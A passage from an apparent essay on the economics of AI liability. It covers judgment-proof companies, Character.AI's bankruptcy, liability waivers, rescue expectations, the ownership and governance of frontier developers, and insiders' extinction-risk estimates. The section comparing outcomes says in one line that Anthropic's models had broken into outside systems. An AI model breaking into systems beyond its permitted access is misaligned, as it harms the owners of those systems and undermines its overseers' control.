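The company spends nothing because of the particular numbers in this example. With this p(x), precautions start to pay for themselves when a company has exactly $1 trillion to lose, so a slightly richer company would spend something. If $1 billion bought as much safety as $10 billion does in the example, the company with $1 trillion would spend $2.3 billion, half of what society would want for the $10 trillion disaster.

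A company's spending on precautions also depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. If it thought the probability of disaster without precautions was 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent, it would spend $23 billion, while society would want it to spend $46 billion to guard against the $10 trillion disaster. A company with capped losses that thinks disaster is likely can therefore be more careful than one that would have to pay for all the damage but thinks disaster is unlikely.

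Changing these numbers doesn't alter the pattern in the table's last two rows. Once the loss exceeds the company's assets, a worse disaster doesn't change what the company spends. In the example, the gap between the company's spending and the spending the full loss would justify is 10·ln(L/W) billion dollars when both amounts are above zero, where L is the loss, W is the company's assets and ln is the natural logarithm. The gap grows slowly, by about $23 billion for every tenfold increase in the loss.

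The company's formula is approximate because it leaves out a small effect that Randolph Beard described in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990). Money that a company has already spent on precautions can't be collected by victims, so the victims in effect pay for part of those precautions. In this example, including the effect raises the company's spending on precautions from nothing to about $0.1 billion.

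The formula also assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm whether or not it took reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence, under which a careful company owes nothing, can lead companies with limited assets to take more care. In the example, a company facing strict liability would need $10 trillion in assets before it chose the full $23 billion of precautions. If courts instead treated $23 billion as reasonable care, a company with about $3.7 trillion would spend it, because doing so would free it from liability. A company with $1 trillion still wouldn't, since being careless would cost it only $10 billion on average. Courts applying negligence must also determine what reasonable care is, which is difficult for a new technology.

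Besides skimping on precautions, a judgment-proof company takes on projects that nobody should. Suppose a project would earn $20 billion but, even with the best precautions, would cost society $33 billion ($23 billion of spending and $10 billion of remaining expected loss). The company goes ahead because it faces a cost of only $10 billion.

This analysis assumes that the company considers only its own expected costs. In practice, its staff may also care about strangers or their own survival, and customers or regulators may punish it before any court does. The model isolates how much the threat of damages adds to those motives, which is very little when losses would far exceed the company's assets.

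### Character.AI runs out of money

Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, was never a frontier developer, but its bankruptcy shows how insolvency affects people with claims against a company. According to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued, alleging that the app had given their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. Early in 2026, the company agreed to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's.

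On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, the part of American law that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from Adams's court declaration, first reported by 404 Media. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and it was still losing $8–9 million a month in August 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and says the company blamed high development costs. Character.AI would probably have been in trouble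 even without any lawsuits, so the case is poor evidence that liability drives AI companies out of business.

The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the buyer gets the assets, while the claims remain against the old company and its creditors divide the proceeds. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. A family with an unsettled lawsuit normally comes after them, alongside the other unsecured creditors, and if the money runs short, each receives the same fraction of what the company owes it. The bankruptcy filing also halts most lawsuits against the company.

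The auction ended in early December, and the company announced the results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. The October filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address what would happen to the lawsuits, so it is still unclear how much the families will receive. Any liability insurance the company bought could increase that amount.

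Disney may have done more than bid in the bankruptcy. Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI’s Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, summarises a Wired report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that it could get the technology without the legal claims. This may not leave the families worse off, because Disney's $20 million goes into the funds that creditors share, and Character.AI said it would close the app if no sale went through. But it means a technology can pass to a new owner while the people it allegedly harmed can only claim against the sale price.

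The case also shows that W in Shavell's model has two meanings. Shareholders stand to lose the market value of their shares, while victims can collect only what a failed company's assets will fetch. Character.AI was worth $1 billion in 2023, and three years later the winning bids came to a little over $52 million, about a twentieth of that. A frontier developer's trillion-dollar valuation rests mostly on future profits, which would shrink or vanish after a catastrophe. So $1 trillion may be a fair estimate of what deters shareholders, but it greatly overstates what victims would receive.

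Victims also usually cannot reclaim money that has already left the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer. Garcia sued after that deal and named Google and the founders as defendants too. A company's bankruptcy does not by itself end claims against others. If there is no one else to sue, though, victims cannot reach most of the money paid out before their claims.

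### Exemptions for vaccines and rockets

Legislators can lower the cap below the company's assets, even to zero, by exempting an activity from liability. The United States did something close to this for childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had led several manufacturers to leave the market. People injured by a vaccine must first claim from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, and they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The PREP Act of 2005 protects the makers of emergency products such as COVID-19 vaccines from almost all claims, except those over wilful misconduct.

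US law only partly limits a space launch company's losses. Under a scheme that Congress created in 1988, the company buys insurance against harm to third parties, up to an amount that the regulator sets and that cannot exceed $500 million. The government has agreed to cover the next $1.5 billion (in 1989 prices) if Congress approves the money. The company is liable for anything above that. Nuclear power has a separate liability cap.

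*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a 2025 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, lists vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile-phone masts and social media as innovations that developed under liability waivers. The waiver for rockets is less generous than the word implies, but the list points to the best economic argument for an exemption, which is that a company rarely captures all the good its product does. Suppose a vaccine is worth 100 to the public, earns its maker 10 and causes side effects costing 12. A maker who had to pay for every side effect would abandon it, and the public would lose a product worth 88 on balance. If AI speeds up medical research in ways its developers can't charge for, full liability could stop projects that most people would want.

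Ball's second argument fits Shavell's model well. He thinks liability alone only weakly encourages companies to prevent the most extreme harms, because the costs are so large that managers avoid thinking about them. Courts also award damages unpredictably, and the fear of lawsuits can slow useful products that would never cause a disaster. Ball suggests that AI developers might accept a regulator with technical standards, perhaps like the US Food and Drug Administration, in exchange for complete protection from lawsuits or a firm limit on damages. If liability does so little to prevent catastrophes, the public would be trading a weak safeguard for a stronger one.

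Whether that is a good bargain depends on the regulator. Vaccine makers got their protection for products that a government agency had tested and approved, and injured children got a fund. The argument is much weaker if either the approval or the fund is missing. Ball also discusses contracts between AI companies and their customers, but concedes that these probably wouldn't cover catastrophic risks by themselves. A reader commenting under the essay similarly objects that the hardest question concerns an injured stranger who has no contract with the developer.

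### Illinois's SB 3444

An Illinois bill introduced in 2026, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". These include property damage of at least $1 billion and, as Wright (2026) reports in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. A developer would be protected only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill and, according to Wired, Anthropic opposed it. In mid-September, Wright still described the bill as a proposal.

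SB 3444's threshold is oddly low. At $10 million a life, 100 deaths amount to $1 billion of harm, which a company worth $1 trillion could pay for a thousand times over. Such a company could pay full damages for any harm between $1 billion and $1 trillion, so ordinary liability works as well in that range as it ever does. The bill would remove most of the threat of damages there. For harm far above $1 trillion, the company's limited assets already leave it little incentive to take care, and the bill would remove the rest.

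In Shavell's model, a company worth $1.75 trillion that might do $1.5 trillion of harm would spend $4.1 billion on precautions if it were fully liable. If it owed nothing, it would spend only what it took to meet the bill's conditions. The exception for recklessness would still give it some reason to take precautions, since a court might well call it reckless to take none against a known danger. But recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would not be liable.

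Compared with the vaccine laws, the bill requires little of developers in return. They have to publish safety documents, but no agency has to approve their models first. Supporters could reply that publication exposes a bad safety plan to criticism, and that a single state lacks the staff and expertise to license frontier models. That may justify weaker regulation, but it is hard to see why victims should give up their claims in exchange.

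### Who asked for what in September 2026

A national argument about exemptions began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for the leading companies to slow AI development together. Because such an agreement may break antitrust law, which forbids companies to collude, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Wright reports.

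Three days later the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a congressional committee that the government should not give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026), he described their position as an offer to slow down in return for a liability waiver. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make the creators liable for what they build. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) describes a CNBC interview the following week in which he repeated the point and imagined companies warning of a 10 per cent chance of extinction while asking the government to relieve them of liability.

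Amodei instead requested an antitrust waiver, which would protect companies from prosecution for talking to each other without changing a victim's right to sue. Neither FedScoop nor Wright cites any AI company that asked for a liability exemption that month. The closest example both mention is OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability bill earlier in the year, but that was a request to one state and was not tied to a slowdown.

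OpenAI's reply was also about antitrust rather than liability. Wright cites a Bloomberg report in which Chris Lehane, the company's head of global policy, said OpenAI did not currently believe an antitrust waiver was necessary, since it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Lehane was not withdrawing OpenAI's support for the liability protection it had backed in Illinois. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was also talking about antitrust when he said that everyone should be deeply suspicious of the companies' request.

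Bessent misdescribed the request, but his argument still deserves an answer. Refusing an exemption keeps the companies liable for harm they could pay for, and Shavell's model supports him on harm of that size. But liability is least effective against extinction, the danger Bessent chose as his example. No court would be left to award damages, and a company's assets would cover almost none of the loss.

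The refusal also leaves developers with whatever liability present law imposes, which is uncertain. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or whether it or its customer should pay when an AI agent causes damage. Even without a legal exemption, a developer that expects victims to win only half of their cases expects to pay only half of the damages, which weakens its incentive to prevent even harm it could easily afford to compensate.

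### When companies expect a rescue

In his CNBC interview, Bessent also said the government could not tell the companies that it was "going to take responsibility" for them. Governments sometimes take responsibility for companies without having promised to. If a company is too important to close, lenders and shareholders may expect a rescue and act as if it were guaranteed, as economists think many did with large banks before 2008.

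In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" for the loans that pay for data centres, then said that the company was not seeking one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted such guarantees. But in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen around the same time, he said he expected the government to end up as insurer of last resort for AI, as it had in financial crises. Although Altman was predicting this rather than requesting it, investors who believe him have less reason to worry about their losses in a disaster.

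How much a government rescue weakens a company's incentive to take precautions depends on whom it protects. If the government pays the victims and then takes whatever it can from the company, the shareholders lose as much as they would have without a rescue. When the United States rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took nearly 80 per cent of the ownership, so the shareholders lost heavily, while the firms that had traded with AIG got their money. Owners have less reason to be careful if they expect a rescue to spare them some of the loss. Suppose the owners of a company worth $1.75 trillion expect the government to keep it running after a disaster and leave them half of its value, so that they have only $0.875 trillion at stake. In Shavell's example, the company's spending on precautions against a $10 trillion disaster then falls from $5.6 billion to nothing.

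An advance refusal like Bessent's may not remove that expectation. By the time of a disaster, the armed forces, hospitals and banks might rely on the developer's models, and its engineers might be the people best able to contain the damage. The government would then have strong reasons to keep the company open, whatever an earlier Treasury Secretary had said. A government could make its refusal more believable by planning beforehand how to keep essential services running while wiping out the shareholders, much as regulators now require large banks to plan for their own failure.

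## What founders, employees and investors at AI companies stand to gain and lose

Limited liability protects every shareholder in the same way, but the people who run AI companies differ widely in how many shares they own, how many they have sold and how many votes they control. Anthropic had to publish these figures before its listing in November 2026, so outsiders know more about its owners than about OpenAI's.

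### Who owns Anthropic

Seven people left OpenAI in January 2021 to found Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculates from the prospectus that each of them owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4 per cent of the company. At the offer price of $83 a share, each stake was worth about $20 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, puts the combined holdings of the 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. A few hundred early employees raise that average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that about 600 people hold more than $100 million each.

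Before Anthropic's listing, its founders owned about 10 per cent of the company, and employees held options and other awards over roughly another 17 per cent. Most of the rest belonged to outside investors, some of which are also Anthropic's suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud computing over ten years. Amazon would keep what it had earned as a supplier even if its Anthropic shares became worthless.

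Anthropic's founders sold only 1.4 per cent of their shares in the offering. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), each sold 3,378,378 shares at the offer price, for about $280 million. Anthropic (2026) gives the total sold by existing shareholders as 23,648,646, exactly seven times that number, so only the seven founders sold. Novaknown notes that someone who bought at the first market price of $111.50 had lost 27 per cent by 24 November, while the founders' $280 million each was safe. But the shares the founders kept fell in price along with everyone else's.

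Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can't sell many more shares for up to 365 days, although they may sell some after about 180. Employees can sell sooner. They could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results. At $83 a share, an employee with the average holding could have made $4.4 million on the first day and could have made a total of about $20 million by early 2027.

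Employees' options are less of a one-way bet than options to buy at the current share price. Those become worthless after any fall, so their holders lose nothing more if the price falls further. Anthropic's employees can buy at an average of $2.91, so their options keep some value until the shares have fallen by more than 96 per cent, and they lose almost as much as shareholders when the price drops. But most of what they lose is a windfall rather than savings, and people may guard a windfall less carefully.

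### Votes that do not depend on shares

Anthropic's founders can keep control of the company while owning very little of it. A single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters but no claim on profits, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A company owned by the seven founders holds that share. A founder can remain an owner of that company by keeping 2 per cent of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. If all seven kept only that minimum, they would own about $2.8 billion of shares, less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and would still control a majority of the vote on most matters.

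The rule lets the founders give away their wealth without giving up control. Each has pledged 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropy, and the pledged shares were worth $112 billion in total at the offer price. The pledges are not binding. Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not set dates, amounts or recipients.

Investors bought shares on these terms even though the prospectus warned of catastrophic or existential risks. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the document that people inside the company share this concern and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing still plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misaligned models mostly as an ordinary business problem.

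The business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) objects, in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, that the company describes how AI could harm its shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. The law requires no more of a prospectus, but this leaves the public without a comparable document about the risks it faces.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. A restructuring in October 2025 ended the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26 per cent of the company. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors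 held the rest.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has no equity in the company. He told Vanity Fair that if putting the mission first makes the share price drop, "then it falls", according to Dina (2026) in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal valued his personal investments at at least $2.8 billion, including stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman has also ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, calling this an "ill-advised moment" because of the work needed on safety. Staff can still cash out without a listing, as current and former employees did in October 2025, when they sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in a private sale.

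Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, so their exposure now comes from Alphabet shares and their reputations. A failed AI model would hurt Alphabet less than it would hurt Anthropic, because Alphabet also has a large advertising business. That business could also pay for much more harm, if a court could order it to, but limited liability can protect a parent company, like other shareholders, from a subsidiary's debts.

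SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and went public in June at a value of $1.77 trillion. Musk controls SpaceX, and his stake in it makes up much of his fortune, which Fore puts at $900 billion. An AI disaster that bankrupted SpaceX would therefore cost him far more than Anthropic's collapse would cost any of its founders. Altman would have no OpenAI shares to lose if OpenAI failed.

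### Four outcomes compared

The table uses figures close to Anthropic's, for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The founder holds $19.7 billion of shares and $280 million in cash from earlier sales. The employee has sold all their shares for a total of $20 million. The diversified investor has $100,000 in savings, 2 per cent of it in this company. Outsiders own no shares, and the last column adds their losses together.

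| Outcome | Founder | Employee who has sold | Diversified investor | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed product that takes 5% off the share price | $1 billion | Nothing, or perhaps a job | $100 | A service some of them wanted |
| A $1 billion incident, with damages paid in full | $13 million | Nothing | About $1 | Up to $1 billion, later repaid as far as money can |
| A $1 trillion catastrophe that bankrupts the company | $19.7 billion | None of the $20 million | $2,000, plus losses on other shares | Roughly $750 billion after compensation |
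| Human extinction | Life | Life | Life | Life |

The founder loses about 75 times as much from the failed product as from the $1 billion incident, even though only the incident hurts anyone. Damages of $1 billion are tiny for such a company. If news of the incident also frightened customers and cut the share price by 5 per cent, the founder would lose another $1 billion, so founders might lose far more from small disasters through the share price than through court-ordered damages. But investors might not be put off. They bought Anthropic's shares weeks after reading that its models had broken into outside systems.

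The $750 billion figure depends on how much cash victims could reach. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The listing brought in about $92 billion before fees, and a private sale of shares to Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and four other companies added $26 billion. If Anthropic spent none of this and victims received all of it, they would recover about a quarter of their losses. They would probably get less, because Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and suppliers left with broken contracts would claim a share of the money.

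Shareholders, however, would lose $1.5 trillion in a catastrophe that did $1 trillion of harm, even though most of the victims' losses would go uncompensated. An AI company's owners can therefore lose more from a disaster than its victims do.

Each founder would lose nearly 99 per cent of their Anthropic wealth, which is surely enough to discourage most people, as Taleb and Sandis require. But the remaining $280 million would still pay for a very comfortable life, so the loss would hurt a founder who mainly wants security less than one who wants to give billions away or to be rich compared with other billionaires. The employee who has sold her stock comes closest to the Rubin trade, because she keeps everything she earned from building the system. Until she sells, she shares the company's losses, and new stock grants would expose her again.

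### Cutting the gain instead of adding a loss

Most proposals for skin in the game try to make developers lose more when things go wrong, but a government or a company's founders could instead limit developers' gains. In Jensen and Meckling's example of an indebted company, shareholders preferred a gamble that paid them 50 or nothing, an average of 25, to a certain 20. If a rule capped their total return at 30, the gamble would pay 30 or nothing, an average of 15, and they would choose the certain 20.

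A cap on shareholders' gains has a great advantage over liability because it does not require the company to be able to pay for a disaster. The cap applies only when a project succeeds and the money exists, so it works even for an uninsurable risk, a possible loss too large for any insurer or court judgment to cover. Suppose a project would either add $1.5 trillion to the value of a company already worth $1.5 trillion or destroy the company. Its shareholders would do better on average by going ahead as long as the chance of disaster was below 50 per cent. If they could gain no more than $15 billion, they would do better by going ahead only if the chance was below about 1 per cent.

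A cap on investors' returns reduces the reward for safe projects as well as risky ones, and investors can take their money to a rival without a cap. OpenAI faced this problem. Altman said in 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the field, but not when there were many. The original cap was also too high to restrain much. An early investor who put in $10 million could still make $1 billion, so the cap would not affect the many gambles that pay less.

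#### Non-profit control

A company can also give control to people who do not profit from it. OpenAI had this arrangement in November 2023, when the board of its non-profit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The staff stood to lose money if a pending share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion fell through, though many may have acted out of loyalty or because they thought the board had behaved badly. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not run the company without its staff.

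At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI equity worth about $140.2 billion and share rights worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). When OpenAI restructured, it said those rights would bring the Foundation more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Like stock options, the rights gain value from volatility. The Foundation's directors don't personally receive the money, but if the Foundation slowed OpenAI down, it would reduce the funds it plans to spend on good causes.

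#### Public benefit status and Anthropic's trust

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, which must balance the public's interests against their shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This status does not cap anyone's profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, and in a listed company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Other people whom the company injures can sue for the injury, but not for its failure to consider their interests. A company can also drop the status easily, and xAI did so in 2024.

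The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who include former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, elect a majority of the company's board and must have no financial interest in it. The argument in Taleb's 2018 book would bar them from release decisions because they take no risk. Yet courts want judges who have no stake in a case, and trustees who don't gain or lose money based on how quickly a model is released can at least judge the release without financial bias. But they lack a founder's strong personal reason to find out what could go wrong.

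The trust's independence may matter less than its power. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks its members look better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a LessWrong user called loops, describes the board in early October. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one vacant, so its appointees did not outnumber the other directors, and the chief executive could break ties. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders can't check exactly when others may override or dissolve it.

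#### Giving the money away

If Anthropic's founders honor their pledges, they will keep a fifth of their gains. In Taleb and Sandis's model, this alone would not change the agent's choice of project, because it lowers her pay from both projects by the same proportion. Her expected pay falls from 198 to about 40 for the dangerous project B and from 4.7 to 0.9 for the safer project A, so she still prefers B. Her choice can change if she also faces a loss that does not shrink with her share of the gains, such as disgrace. If she counts the disgrace of B failing as a loss of 50, she expects a net gain of 148 from B before the pledge and a net loss of 10 after it, so after the pledge she chooses A.

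This assumes, implausibly for a philanthropist, that she doesn't care about the money she gives away. Someone with $280 million has little personal use for another $10 billion, but she may want to spend it on fighting particular diseases. A pledge could therefore make her care more about a high share price than if she meant to keep the money. Anthropic's scheme for employees strengthens this effect. About half of them take part, according to Canelakes, and the company adds three shares for every share that a long-serving employee pledges. Its Public Benefit Fund, which started with 5 per cent of the company, can receive another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the fund and the founders' and employees' pledges together commit roughly a fifth of Anthropic's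 shares to public benefit. These commitments spread the gains more widely, which is a good reason to make them, but they also give charities a reason to want the company to grow.

### When money is not the motive

Altman has no shares in OpenAI, yet the company has raced as hard as its rivals. Besides money, people want to be first, to be famous, to hold power or to do what they believe is right. Anthropic's founders promised to give away most of their money but arranged to keep 50.1 per cent of the votes, which suggests that they value control more than wealth. But they may want control to stop shareholders from pushing safety aside. A leader who believes that only his company can be trusted with the technology will want power for the same reason that he wants safety.

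Tan's model of two rivals shows why motives other than money matter. Each rival races for any prize above about 11, although only a prize above about 122 justifies the danger. Suppose the prize is worth 200 to each rival, 150 in money and 50 in glory. If a law takes away the money, both still race for the remaining 50. They are worse off than before the law, because the prize is now too small to justify the danger even to the winner. Cutting the gain helps in this model only if it brings the whole prize below about 11.

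Competition also pushes companies to move faster than their leaders might prefer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded developers' safety practices in December 2025 and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. If personal wealth at stake were the main thing that made leaders careful, xAI should have scored highest of the four and OpenAI lowest. The grades therefore count against the idea that a huge personal stake is enough, though four companies are far too few to prove anything and the grades reflect policies and published evidence rather than harm. A fine also won't do much to influence a leader who cares little about money.

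### The benefits developers do not keep

The strongest objection to the comparison is that developers also fail to collect most of the good they do. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied them and prices fell, so customers received nearly all the rest. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will not capture a large part of the gains. They would receive too little of the benefit as well as bear too little of the harm, and the two errors might offset each other.

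Whether the benefits a company doesn't keep offset the harm its shareholders don't bear depends on the size of the disaster. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a project that would either double its value or destroy it. If the company keeps 2 per cent of the benefits, success is worth $75 trillion to society. Society gains on average if (1 − p) × 75 is greater than p × H, where p is the probability of disaster and H is the harm in trillions of dollars. The shareholders gain on average if p is below 50 per cent, for any H above the $1.5 trillion they can lose.

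| Harm if the project fails | Highest risk worth taking for society | Highest risk worth taking for shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 88% | 50% |
| $75 trillion | 50% | 50% |
| $82,000 trillion (extinction) | 0.09% | 50% |

So the objection succeeds when the disaster would cost less than success is worth to everyone. In the first row, shareholders are too cautious, and extra liability would make them more so. For extinction, the uncaptured benefits hardly matter. Shareholders would accept a risk more than 500 times as high as society should, even if the company is credited with $75 trillion of benefits.

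Few people would accept an 88 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster, despite what the first row implies. The calculation assumes that a dollar gained by one person offsets a dollar lost by another, but the people who enjoy cheaper software may not be the people a released virus kills. The 2 per cent is also an average over ordinary innovations. A developer might keep much more if its AI could do most jobs and few others could copy it, or less if cheap rivals followed within months.

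The objection also concerns whether to build a system, not how carefully to build it. In Shavell's example, the company skipped precautions that were worth far more to society than to itself. Benefits to customers don't change that choice, because the company receives 2 per cent of those benefits with or without the precautions. If anything, the benefits make precautions more valuable to society, since a disaster might also deprive the public of a useful product. If developers earn too little from socially valuable work, a government can pay them for it directly, with prizes or research grants, and still charge them for the harm they cause.

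Precautions that delay a useful product are harder to judge. If a developer keeps 2 per cent of the benefits, a delay that costs it $1 billion could cost the public $49 billion. But this holds only if nobody else would supply the same product in the meantime. Suppose two companies are about to release similar systems, each worth $1 trillion a year to the public, and one can release a month before the other by skipping some tests. The public gains a month of use, worth about $83 billion. If being first also lets that company take $100 billion of profit that its rival would have earned, it gains more from skipping the tests than the public does, even if it keeps only 2 per cent of the technology's long-run value.

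## Whether dying in the catastrophe counts as skin in the game

Extinction is the one outcome in which a founder, an employee, an investor and a stranger would all lose the same thing. When AI developers are accused of gambling with other people's lives, their defenders' best reply is therefore that a founder who destroyed humanity would die too, along with his family. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), expect their readers to raise this point. "If everyone dies, they die too," they write in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It.

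The reply that developers would die too is a good one by the standards of Taleb and Sandis, who want a cook to test his own food. Death is a far harsher penalty than losing a fortune, no court has to impose it, and limited liability can't cap it. Some defenders compare the developer to a king who takes the new vaccine he has ordered for his subjects. They conclude that developers already have every reason to be careful, and that if they carry on, they must think the work is safe.

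The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recalls in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear test, in 1945, might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, though in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". The physicists would have died with everyone else, and they did check the risk, but they went ahead with some doubt remaining and without asking anyone outside the project.

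### What insiders said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Pringle wrongly gives 10 per cent as Hubinger's maximum.

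Other prominent people in AI have given estimates of the same order. The table draws on Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and the page by Yudkowsky and Soares.

| Person | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction |
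| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | "Doom", loosely defined |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | "Doom" |

Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. The figures also describe different events, and Amodei's includes some catastrophes he might survive. But people's behaviour depends on what they believe, even when their grounds are weak, and most of the people in the table believe the danger is large while they or their companies keep building AI. If they mean what they say, we can't infer from their continued work that they think it is safe.

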